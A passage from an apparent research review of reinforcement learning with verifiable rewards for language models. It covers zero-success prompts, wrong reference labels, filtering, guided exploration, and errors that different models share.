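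These wrong answers came from the base model itself, so it was already strongly inclined to give them. As a result, it earned about two and a half times as much reward on them during training as on correct labels. Its solutions grew shorter and less varied. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Other experiments had flipped rewards at random and found little harm, but random flips are a much milder error than a wrong reference answer. If the verifier flips 40 percent of its verdicts independently, a correct answer still earns the reward 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 40 percent, so on average the update still favors correct answers. A wrong reference answer causes the same error on every rollout, each time the prompt comes up, so more sampling doesn't average it out.

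The researchers also tested whether dynamic sampling protects a model from bad labels. They trained with half the labels wrong, using five modified algorithms, two of which included dynamic sampling. None consistently beat plain GRPO on the same data, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

Dynamic sampling couldn't help because it checks only whether the rewards in a group differ, not whether the reference answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 40, correctly, in 90 percent of its rollouts and 41 in the other 10 percent. In a group of 16, both answers appear about 81 percent of the time. The filter keeps all of these groups whether the reference answer is 40 or 41, since changing the label only swaps the passes and the failures.

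One result seems to contradict the idea that unreachable labels are harmless in themselves. When the researchers replaced every answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Most of these labels would never match a rollout, but some would, especially small numbers that often turn up as answers. A lone match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and this run had no correct labels to counteract it and no KL penalty to limit how far the model moved. That such matches caused the drop is an inference from the set-up, but it fits the different result in Yang and colleagues' runs, where inactive labels were strings that hardly ever matched and at least a tenth of the labels were correct.

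### Errors that people made

The same researchers then studied errors already present in BIRD, a dataset for translating ordinary questions into SQL database queries. They took 600 training questions at random, checked each reference query by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62 percent. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the uncorrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set.

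The loss is about as large as with entirely wrong maths labels, but the cause may be different. Human errors in BIRD must include both active errors, which are wrong queries that a model would sometimes write, and inactive errors, which it never would. The uncorrected set had only 228 sound questions, compared with 600 in the corrected one. The models may have lost accuracy because active errors misled them, because inactive errors left them with too little to learn from, or both. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that correcting a small dataset is worth the effort. Deleting every question with a bad reference would have stopped the models from being misled but still left them with too little to learn from.

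### Evidence for the middle of the range

Studies that recommend filtering usually remove more than the prompts a model never solves. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) kept only prompts whose current pass rate fell within a band centred on 50 percent, such as 20 to 80 percent, and refilled the batch to a fixed size. It reports average gains of 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, in less than half the training steps that plain GRPO needed.

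Their theory concerns the distance between the starting model and the best model that training could reach under a KL penalty of weight β. For a prompt with pass rate p, they derive this distance as

D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

and argue that it is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at a pass rate of one half. The formula for D is right but the bound doesn't hold in general. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120 and the supposed minimum is 0.125. The bound is really an approximation for strong penalties. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, D is largest at a pass rate of about 10 percent, where it is 6.7, and falls to 4.3 at 50 percent. Taken exactly, the theory says that a model has most to gain from prompts it rarely solves.

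Training on the balanced band can still make sense. D measures how far the model could eventually move, but each training step depends on the rewards in one group of rollouts, which vary most when about half the rollouts pass. A rarely solved prompt can therefore move the model further in the long run but moves it less per step. At a pass rate of exactly zero, D and the variation in rewards are both zero.

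Bae and colleagues also ran a version that dropped only the groups in which every rollout failed. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 24.9 over five maths benchmarks, compared with 26.3 for plain GRPO. Nearly all of the difference comes from one AIME problem and three AMC problems, so it is not evidence of harm, and still less of benefit. The result suggests that the gains from balanced filtering come from filtering prompts at other success rates. The model also earned rewards for format and language, so an all-wrong group could still have carried some gradient, which the filter discarded.

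When prompts were filtered before training instead, the results seemed to depend on which model's pass rates were used. Selecting prompts by the pass rates of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 28.4, while using the pass rates of the model being trained gave 26.3, no better than not filtering.

Some evidence also favours training on harder problems. In one experiment, *DE-Venus* ranked 14,000 maths problems by signs of uncertainty in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Base. It obtained reference answers only for the 29 percent that looked most uncertain and discarded the 42 percent that looked easiest. The trained model scored 0.3 points higher on maths and 0.6 points higher on general reasoning than one trained on every problem with every reference answer. Those margins are tiny, but the easy problems were evidently not needed. Because the ranking didn't use pass rates, the experiment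 doesn't show how many of the uncertain problems the model would never solve.

### Penalising the groups in which every answer fails

Instead of dropping all-wrong groups, a developer can learn from them directly. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a method called RL-ZVP, which leaves mixed groups as GRPO treats them and gives zero-variance groups an advantage of their own. In an all-wrong group, token t of a rollout gets

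Aₜ = −α(H_max − Hₜ)

where Hₜ is the token's entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was when it wrote that token, H_max is the highest entropy in the rollout, and α sets the overall strength. Every token becomes less likely except the most uncertain one, which has an advantage of zero. The penalty is heaviest where the model was surest. The idea is to discourage the failed answer while leaving open the points where the reasoning could have branched another way.

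Le and colleagues used RL-ZVP to train models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 4.0 points higher than with GRPO, and RL-ZVP also beat two methods that filter out zero-variance prompts. RL-ZVP rewards all-correct groups as well as penalising all-wrong ones, so the 4.0-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on why the group failed. If the model has a misconception, it assigns high probability to a wrong answer, and the penalty is heaviest on such confident answers. If the problem is just hard, the penalty discourages one failed approach among many, which may help the model explore.

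On a mislabelled prompt, RL-ZVP's penalty pushes the model away from the correct answer. Suppose all eight rollouts correctly answer 40 but the reference answer is 41. GRPO would not update on this prompt, so the wrong label would have no effect. Under RL-ZVP, if the most uncertain token in a rollout has an entropy of 2 and "40" has an entropy near 0, "40" gets an advantage of about −2α. The update makes 40 less likely and spreads its probability over the alternatives, including 41. If a later rollout answers 41, it earns the reward, and the model can then be trained toward the wrong answer.

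The SWE-Gym runs suggest how often this might happen with real tasks. Flawed tasks accounted for 69 percent of the all-wrong groups in runs on the original set. Zhang and colleagues could switch off every suspect check on 29 flawed tasks. When they did, 35 of the 76 all-wrong groups on those tasks contained at least one patch that passed. A penalty would have made the model less likely to produce those patches as well as the bad ones. The maths collections that Le and colleagues used probably have fewer bad labels than SWE-Gym, so their results don't test this risk.

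### Where the results agree

Studies of filtering seem to disagree largely because they hold different things constant. At the start of Le and colleagues' run with the larger model, only about 2 percent of the problems in a batch gave mixed rewards, so dynamic sampling had to draw about 50 times as many prompts to fill each batch. It used about 1.5 times as many rollouts as GRPO but made only 32 updates, compared with GRPO's 1,056. To match GRPO's number of updates, it needed 5.3 times the rollouts. Comparisons at equal numbers of updates will therefore favour filtering, while comparisons at equal numbers of rollouts may not, particularly when the problems are hard for the model.

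The size of the dataset also matters. A developer with hundreds of thousands of problems loses little by replacing an unsolved prompt with a useful one, but in a set of 600 or 800, each sound item dropped or mislabelled is a noticeable loss, and repairing items does more good than removing them.

Only two of these experiments isolate the step of dropping zero-success prompts while keeping the batch or training set the same size. The average was half a point lower after filtering in the SWE-Gym comparison, and 1.4 points lower in Bae and colleagues' version that removed only all-wrong groups. Both differences are well within the noise. Neither experiment showed the gain that developers might expect from removing so many defective items.

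## Unsolved prompts followed over time and retried with help

In 2026, researchers used two methods to find out how many unsolved prompts a model could learn to solve. One kept the prompts in training and tracked the results. The other gave the model part of a solution, trained it, and then tested it without the help. They found many learnable problems among the unsolved prompts, but also a sizeable group that the model solved occasionally but never learned.

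### Counting later successes

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3,795 prompts that the starting model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65 percent of them at least once.

This count can only rise, because a prompt that the model solves once by luck and never again stays in the total. In the paper's standard set-up, the model goes through the data six times with eight rollouts per prompt, so it gets 48 more attempts at each one. On Koyluoglu's fitted curve of pass rates, going from 8 attempts to 56 would leave 54 percent of the prompts unsolved, so a model that learned nothing would still solve the other 46 percent at least once. This is only a rough guide, because the curve comes from a different model and different problems, but luck could account for much of the 65 percent.

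The cumulative share of correct rollouts on these prompts, averaged over groups of eight, reached about 49 percent, which is too high for luck to explain. With every prompt's pass rate fixed at 2 percent, the share would have stayed near 2 percent if it is a running average, and below 10 percent even if it averages each prompt's best group so far. The model must have learned to solve many of the prompts fairly reliably.

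The result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, because Ye and colleagues trained without reference answers. Their method, OM-GRPO, rewards a rollout according to how common its final answer is in the group. Suppose the right answer is 40, and the eight rollouts answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 7 once. GRPO would get no training signal from this group. In its basic form, OM-GRPO gives these answers rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, so it reinforces the reasoning that led to 12. Under OM-GRPO, a prompt with no correct answers therefore keeps changing the model, sometimes in the wrong direction.

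Rewarding agreement can also make a model much less accurate. When every rollout that matched the majority earned a reward, the model ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. OM-GRPO avoids this by training only on the reasoning tokens, not on those of the final answer.

Ye and colleagues used the reference answers only to count successes. A wrong reference answer couldn't mislead the model, but its prompt would probably be among the 35 percent that the model never solved.

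### Rewarded but not learned

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) used ordinary rewards and asked whether a prompt stayed solved. They trained three small models on maths problems with GRPO and dynamic sampling, and followed the prompts that each model initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. Once scores on a separate test stopped improving, they sampled 32 new answers per prompt. They called a prompt unlearnable if the model had earned at least one reward on it during training but its pass rate was still below 10 percent.

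They trained each model three times, and counted a prompt as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed:

| Model | Learned | Rewarded but not learned | Never rewarded in at least one run | Rewarded, but runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

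The fourth column overstates how many prompts were hopeless, because it includes every prompt that was never rewarded in at least one of the three runs. The third column depends on the cut-off, since a prompt that improves from 1 to 9 percent still counts as not learned. Even so, a single success predicted learning poorly, since roughly half of the rewarded prompts for which all the runs gave the same result stayed below 10 percent.

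Chen and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, mainly on the smallest model. To rule out a shortage of correct rollouts as the cause, they sampled 32 rollouts per prompt and trained on eight of them, always one correct and seven wrong. If none of the new rollouts was correct, they replayed a correct one from earlier. The unlearnable prompts still lagged behind the learnable ones. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone, with 64 rollouts per group, also didn't meaningfully raise their average reward.

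They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 of them for unlearnable prompts. The fine-tuned model improved on the easy and learnable prompts but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones. Relaxing the clipping rule and removing the KL penalty made no difference. Training on the other prompts first and adding the unlearnable ones later didn't help either.

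To explain this, the researchers compared the gradients that different prompts produce. To a first approximation, a small update on prompt B changes the log-probability of the correct rollouts on prompt A by

η (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients from the correct rollouts on each prompt and η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on B also improves A. If they are at right angles, it does nothing for A. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Easy prompts mostly scored above 0.7 with one another. Unlearnable prompts scored much lower with everything, including other unlearnable prompts.

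Near-copies of an unlearnable problem were not enough for the model to learn it. In one such problem, the task is to find the positive integer x that satisfies x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379². A variant written by GPT-5 replaces 379 with 991. Both can be solved by noticing that the left side equals (x² + 3x + 1)², yet the gradient similarity between the original and its variants was only 0.30. The researchers also had GPT-5 break problems into smaller steps. The model learned the steps quickly but still failed the original problems.

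The poor quality of a prompt's own correct rollouts may explain why training on them fails. Low similarity to other prompts can't be the reason, since a prompt's gradient always points in its own direction; it explains only why training on other prompts doesn't help. In one problem, the model must find the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. One rollout described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied this by an unexplained one eighth, and also got 32. GRPO gives that derivation full reward, but learning it won't help the model solve the problem again by sound reasoning.

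Wrong reference answers are unlikely to be the main cause of these signs. The reference answer to the volume problem is correct, and a larger model had independently reached the reference answers to the 200 unlearnable prompts in the fine-tuning test. Wrong references could still produce the same signs, because a model can usually reach a wrong answer only through faulty reasoning.

Further general training before reinforcement learning may help. Two 3-billion-parameter models given 20 billion tokens of such training showed higher gradient similarity on hard prompts than the Llama model they came from. However, the researchers did not measure whether the models then learned those prompts. Their results also cover only maths and models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the share of unlearnable prompts could be quite different in a larger model.

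### Starting the solution for the model

Sampling more rollouts is an expensive way to find a first success. Guided exploration raises the chance of one by giving the model the opening of a worked solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct as follows:

1. They collected 256 maths problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.
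2. For each problem, they cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each cut. They kept the shortest opening from which it succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. They added this opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
4. They trained with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions. The update applied only to what the model wrote, so it never learned to copy the human text.
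5. They tested the model on the unguided problems.

They also trained models without guidance, and with easier problems mixed in, which the starting model solved about 30 percent of the time. The table gives the share of hard problems solved in one attempt and within 16 attempts, and single-attempt scores on two maths competitions:

| Training problems | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
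|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

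A pass-rate filter would have deleted all of these problems, but the starting model solved 7.4 percent of them within 16 fresh tries, even after 128 failures on each. Training on them without guidance raised this to 32.9 percent, and guidance added another ten percentage points.

These are scores on the training problems, so the model may have memorised some answers. The gain on the HMMT competition, whose problems were not in the training set, suggests that the model also learned something more general. However, both competitions have few problems, and Qu and colleagues report only one figure per setting.

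Adding 256 easy problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but performance then levelled off below what training on hard problems alone achieved. The researchers attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards. This explanation is plausible because a problem with a 30 percent pass rate gives at least one success in 94 percent of groups of eight attempts, compared with 4 percent for a problem with a 0.5 percent pass rate. Early updates therefore come almost entirely from the easy problems, and they change parameters that the hard problems also depend on.

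In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the model learned the hard problem slightly faster when the easy one was on a related topic, and much more slowly when the easy one was unrelated but of similar difficulty. Training on unsolved prompts separately may therefore recover more of them than keeping them in a large mixed pool and hoping that practice on other problems will help.

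But adding 1,000 easy problems improved the competition scores, raising AIME from 49.6 to 61.9 percent, a far larger gain than guidance produced. A developer who cares about typical competition problems would want to include them, and guidance then recovers most of the resulting loss on hard problems.

Practice with partial solutions can help a model solve problems without them. Qu and colleagues suggest this happens because the model often goes back over the given steps as it reasons, and so learns to continue from points it could have reached by itself. To test this, they instructed the model not to repeat or paraphrase the given steps. It then did better on problems with a partial solution and worse on problems without one, as their explanation predicts.

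Training the model to imitate the same human solutions worked much worse. After supervised fine-tuning on full solutions, it solved 12.4 percent of the hard problems within 16 attempts, and its AIME score fell well below its starting level, to 33.9 percent.

Evidence from physics is less encouraging. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems it almost never solved and supplied the missing physical set-up in five ways, including hints, a teacher's derivation and questions about the set-up. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang found no clear benefit over plain reinforcement learning on new problems. A problem's solve rate rose only after the model had sampled a success on it. The run was small, so Yang could have missed a modest benefit. Performance on new problems is also a stricter test than the scores on POPE's own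 training problems.

### The dispute over reach

Researchers disagree on whether this kind of training can give a model answers it almost never produced before, or only makes its existing successes more frequent. *The Invisible Leash* compares trained models with their starting models on the same questions, using up to 8,192 attempts per maths question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had an unusually long training run. It solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Losses outnumbered gains for every model in the comparison. Chance in sampling would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the imbalance.

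The same comparison shows that training can greatly raise a model's success rate without changing which questions it can solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12 to 96 percent, but the model solved every question within 2,048 attempts both before and after training.

*ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and *The Invisible Leash* supports this for a few tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Another objection comes from Sun and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, showed that models can learn problems they never solve at first if the reward is fine-grained enough. With partial credit, failed rollouts can receive different rewards, so an all-wrong group still provides a gradient.

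The training method seems to matter too. *The Invisible Leash* compares supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, which discards groups of answers that are all wrong, starting from the same model and the same 103,000 problems. With 256 attempts per question, fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six maths tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On the Minerva test, DAPO scored 40.8 percent with one attempt, compared with 36.0 percent for fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2 percent, compared with 66.9 percent. Discarding unsolved prompts may contribute to that loss, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell. Fine-tuning failed in POPE, however, perhaps because short human solutions are so unlike the way a model reasons.

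Counts based on thousands of attempts can be inflated by lucky guesses. If a verifier accepted a worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts, a model would have a 56 percent chance of appearing to solve a question within 8,192 attempts. A starting model whose answers vary more is more likely to match the reference answer by accident, so some of the "lost" questions may never have been solved by sound reasoning.

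Yang used far fewer attempts but checked the results more closely. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, looking for problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the same effect in the other direction, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score. For two recipes that train with hints, the net gain was at most 1.8 points. Of 121 physics problems that at first seemed to be solved only by the trained model, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 no longer fit that description when Yang generated the answers again, and nine were explained by how the answer was written. Only the remaining three involved physics that the starting model hadn't managed.

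Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "out of reach." Suppose training raises a problem's pass rate from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. The starting model would fail 128 attempts in a row 88 percent of the time, so POPE would probably count the problem as newly solved. The same model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,192 attempts, so *The Invisible Leash* would count the problem as one it could already solve. Both descriptions are correct, but POPE's is more relevant to a developer deciding which prompts to delete, because nobody using the model will sample 8,192 answers to find a good one.

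### Retries as evidence about the label

When a reference answer is hard to guess, an unaided success is good evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model matches a wrong reference in one rollout in 1,000 and solves a hard but correctly labelled problem in one in 50. In 48 further attempts, it would match the reference at least once on about 5 percent of the mislabelled prompts and 62 percent of the correctly labelled ones. If a third of all the prompts were mislabelled, only about 4 percent of those with a match would be. An unaided success is weaker evidence on programming tasks, where a model can pass an unfair test by chance, as probably happened in the SWE-Gym audit.

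A pass rate that keeps rising after the first success adds little evidence, because training on a wrong label would also raise it. Retrying the prompt with a model that hasn't trained on it, and reading the reasoning, is more informative. The reasoning has to be read because any automatic check would count the rollout that turned a prism into a square as a success.

A guided success is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because the opening comes from the same source as the reference answer. If the opening contains the error, the model may follow it to the wrong answer and earn a reward. Guidance can therefore cause a wrong label to affect training when it otherwise would not. If the source went wrong only in the last line, the opening is sound, and a capable model will reach the right answer but fail the check.

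When a model fails a problem without help, the failure could have nearly any explanation, even if the model was trained with help. After guided training, 57 percent of POPE's hard problems were still unsolved after 16 attempts, and the scores don't show which of them are defective. There is more reason to suspect a defective problem when the model fails after being given most of a solution, because little of the difficulty remains. Problems that the model can't solve from any partial solution would be good candidates for checking by hand.

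## Wrong answers the model gives consistently

A pass rate of zero doesn't show what the wrong answers were. A model that gives 48 different wrong numbers in 48 attempts at a question probably has no method that works. If more than half of the attempts give the same wrong number, they probably share a specific mistake, unless the reference answer is wrong.

### Shared mistakes in environmental science

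In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) screened out faulty problems before they looked at the errors. They gave 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science to 16 set-ups (nine models, most run both with and without reasoning), and each set-up had to answer by writing code. Each set-up tried each problem three times, for 48 runs per problem.

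The researchers then examined the problems with the fewest passes. They excluded a problem if the models' numbers matched the reference after a change of order, sign or unit, if the researchers couldn't independently confirm the reference, or if the disagreement came from the reading of the question or the choice of published curve. They excluded eight of 11 candidates, including the one with the fewest passes (2 of 48). Three other problems had once looked just as hard but turned out to be ambiguous, and after repairs the models passed them in 34 to 39 of 48 runs. Most of the persistent failures were therefore poor evidence of a misconception.

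The three remaining problems failed in different ways:

| Problem | Runs that passed | Most common wrong value | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective gravity | 8 | 0.345%, in 27 of 47 runs | Treating the Earth as a rigid sphere |
| Saturation vapour density | 9 | 2.56 km, in 21 of 48 runs | Leaving out one term of a derivative |
| Supersaturation in a cloud | 12 | None, apart from a few zeros | No shared method |

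The gravity problem is the clearest case of a shared mistake. The common answer is exactly half the correct 0.69 percent, even though the problem's text gives the figure as 0.7. The 27 runs that gave this answer are not all independent evidence, because some set-ups used settings that make a model's repeated answers nearly identical. But each of the 16 set-ups had only three runs, so at least nine set-ups made the mistake. Eleven set-ups never solved the problem, and a filter based on three attempts would have dropped it for all eleven.

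The vapour problem is weaker evidence. The shared wrong answer is off by 5.5 percent, just outside the 5 percent tolerance, and the researchers had excluded another problem because its typical answer was off by 6.5 percent. In eleven more runs, the model did the physics correctly and failed only because it left out one of the four quantities requested.

The supersaturation problem was simply hard. The answers in its 36 failures ranged over more than 40 orders of magnitude, and one model's three answers included 7,143 and 1.4 million. The strongest set-ups solved it every time.

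A repeated wrong answer is more informative when someone can name the mistake behind it. Ran and colleagues built 67 "traps" by changing one detail of a problem so that the usual method would give a particular wrong answer, which they recorded before testing. In one trap, the task is to find how fast the temperature changes when the air is 5°C warmer for every 100 km to the east. The original problem had an "east wind", which blows from the east and brings warmer air. The trap changes this to an "eastward wind", which blows from the west and brings cooler air, so the temperature falls by 0.001°C per second. In eight of 27 runs, the answer was a rise of 0.001°C per second.

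Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. On traps whose original problem a model could solve, the failure rate fell from 36 percent for the weakest set-up to 3 percent for the strongest. This comparison favors the strongest models, because the researchers included a trap only if a leading model had solved it. The main benchmark has a similar bias. It included a problem only after models from three developers had derived an answer, which excluded most errors that all of them share.

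### When the answers agree against the reference

While building the benchmark, Ran and colleagues also found misprints in textbook answer keys when the models' answers disagreed with the book. But on the gravity problem, a majority vote of the models' answers would have replaced the correct answer with a value half as large. They therefore relied on the printed answer where there was one, and had an expert rederive every answer admitted to the benchmark.

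A rule like Magistral's, which deletes prompts where the model's majority answer contradicts the reference, removes both prompts with wrong references and prompts on which the model has a misconception. In an invented example, suppose that on 200 prompts, nearly all of a model's rollouts agree on an answer that contradicts the reference. The reference is wrong on 120 of them, and the model has a misconception on the other 80. Deleting all 200 loses the 80 sound prompts. Replacing every reference with the model's answer would repair 120 labels and corrupt 80.

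A developer could ask a second model from another family. The usefulness of its answers depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes:

| Second model's answer | Wrong reference (120 prompts) | Misconception, unrelated errors (80) | Misconception, shared errors (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first model's | 108 | 4 | 40 |
| Same as the reference | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Something else | 12 | 26 | 10 |

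If the two models' errors are unrelated, the models agree on 112 prompts, and the reference answer is wrong on 108 of those, or 96 percent. If they often make the same errors, they agree on 148 prompts, and the reference answer is wrong on 108 of those, or only 73 percent. Relabelling all 148 would corrupt 40 correct labels. A third model that tends to make the same errors would add little.

A second model that reaches the reference answer provides better evidence, because two sources rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident. In the example, this check identifies 50 misconceptions if errors are unrelated and 30 if they are shared. It works less well for multiple-choice questions, where a model can match a wrong reference by guessing.

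Human experts can settle many of the remaining cases, provided they work out their own answer before seeing the model's answer or the reference answer. Their time is expensive, so it makes sense to give them the prompts on which models contradict the reference answer and no model produces it.

An executable or formal check doesn't depend on what models learned from their training text. A program can substitute a proposed solution into an equation or compare a fast algorithm's output with that of a slow, reliable one, and a proof checker can verify each step of an argument. But someone first has to translate the question into code or formal language, and a misconception can enter at that point. The models in Ran and colleagues' study computed their answers by running code, which applied the wrong formula without raising an error.

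Under GRPO, a prompt that exposes a misconception is worth keeping only if the model eventually produces the right answer. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct and the other seven give the same wrong answer, that answer receives a combined advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong answer if all seven were different. GRPO may therefore weaken a repeated error quickly after the first success.

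### How often models share errors

The best evidence for using a second model comes from *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), which studied wrong answers that a model repeats across several samples. Different models often repeated different errors, and combining one model's internal signals with another's made these errors easier to detect. Errors that varied between samples were much less common in larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or more so. A larger model's zero-success prompts may therefore include a greater share of misconceptions. The study compared models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning removes a given model's misconceptions.

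Other studies found that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the choices of two closely related Llama models matched 97 percent of the time. The rate was higher for models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing a weak second model with a strong one doesn't ensure independent errors.

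In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, but the majority's disagreement with the reference answer would still have been a poor reason to delete a question.

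On multiple-choice tests, models agree partly because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair of models with a baseline calculated from the other models on the same question. This correction helps explain why two models agree, but it matters less for checking labels, because a tempting wrong answer misleads the second model whatever makes it tempting. The gravity problem wasn't multiple-choice, so its repeated answer needs another explanation.

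Open-ended forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. The problem is probably worse in forecasting than in maths, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, and maths problems have no such events.

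### Training a vision model on its own failures

*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when a developer collects a model's failures and trains on them. Qi and Wang used labels from two existing datasets to generate millions of pairs of yes/no questions about photographs. The questions in a pair, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?", differ in one detail and have opposite answers. They counted a pair as a failure if Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that takes images and text, contradicted either label.

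One of the researchers examined 100 failures by hand and found 45 clear model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. The same person disagreed with the labels on about 17 percent of pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed, so selecting failures had roughly doubled the share of bad labels.

To filter them, Qi and Wang had three models from other developers answer each question without seeing its label. They kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels, which left a third of the 45,430 failures they checked. On the 100 audited pairs, the filter removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels but also a third of the genuine model errors, perhaps including some that the three models also made. Qi and Wang calibrated the filter on the same 100 pairs, so it may perform worse on new ones.

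They then trained the model on 12,000 pairs of each kind, mixed with general material to preserve its other skills. They measured how many held-out failures each version repaired, and its accuracy on a "gold" test of 747 pairs. The gold pairs were sampled regardless of failure, and a researcher labelled them from the image alone:

| Training pairs | Held-out failures answered correctly | Gold test |
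|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Unverified failures | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Verified failures | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Verified pairs chosen at random | 73.4% | 92.0% |

Training on unverified failures left the model 6.6 points below its starting accuracy on the gold test, even though the repair rate looked good. Most of the loss came from questions with a negation, such as whether there is no toaster in a picture. When the object was absent, accuracy on these questions fell from 88 to 4 percent, because the model had learned to answer from the wording and ignore the image. The repair rate was misleading because a simple classifier that saw only the text of the questions could answer 73.2 percent of the held-out failures.

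Training on verified failures repaired a weakness. The starting model did well on left and right but answered only 42.9 percent of the gold pairs about above and below correctly, and training raised this to 95.6 percent. But training also lowered accuracy on negations from 88.7 to 79.7 percent. On a separate set of photographs, the share of correct answers about objects under other objects fell from 84.5 to 26.4 percent, even though the model could still pick the right caption for those photographs.

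Randomly chosen verified pairs did almost as well on the gold test as verified failures. In this experiment, checking the labels mattered much more than focusing on what the model got wrong.

Qi and Wang used supervised fine-tuning, so every wrong label affected the model. In GRPO, a wrong label has no effect if no rollout matches it, but this protection would be weak for yes/no questions. The wrong label is then the only alternative to the right answer, so a model will sometimes sample it unless it gives the right answer a very high probability.

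Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, found a much higher share of genuine failures. Their method, AuditDM, trains one model to write questions and alter images so that a target model disagrees with the consensus of several other models. In 1,000 of these disagreements checked by hand, the target was wrong in 81.3 percent, the question was ambiguous in 11.5 percent, and the image didn't contain the answer in 7.2 percent. Training on such examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMBench, a test of image understanding, from 67.6 to 75.0. Training on the same images without AuditDM raised it to 69.6.

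The difference from Qi and Wang's 45 percent probably reflects where the reference answers came from. Qi and Wang compared the model with old dataset labels, while AuditDM uses no stored labels and keeps only questions on which the other models agree. With this screening, AuditDM can find mistakes peculiar to one model but not errors the target shares with the other models, because then there is no disagreement to detect. It would have missed a mistake as widespread as the one in the gravity problem.

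### Making the majority answer the label

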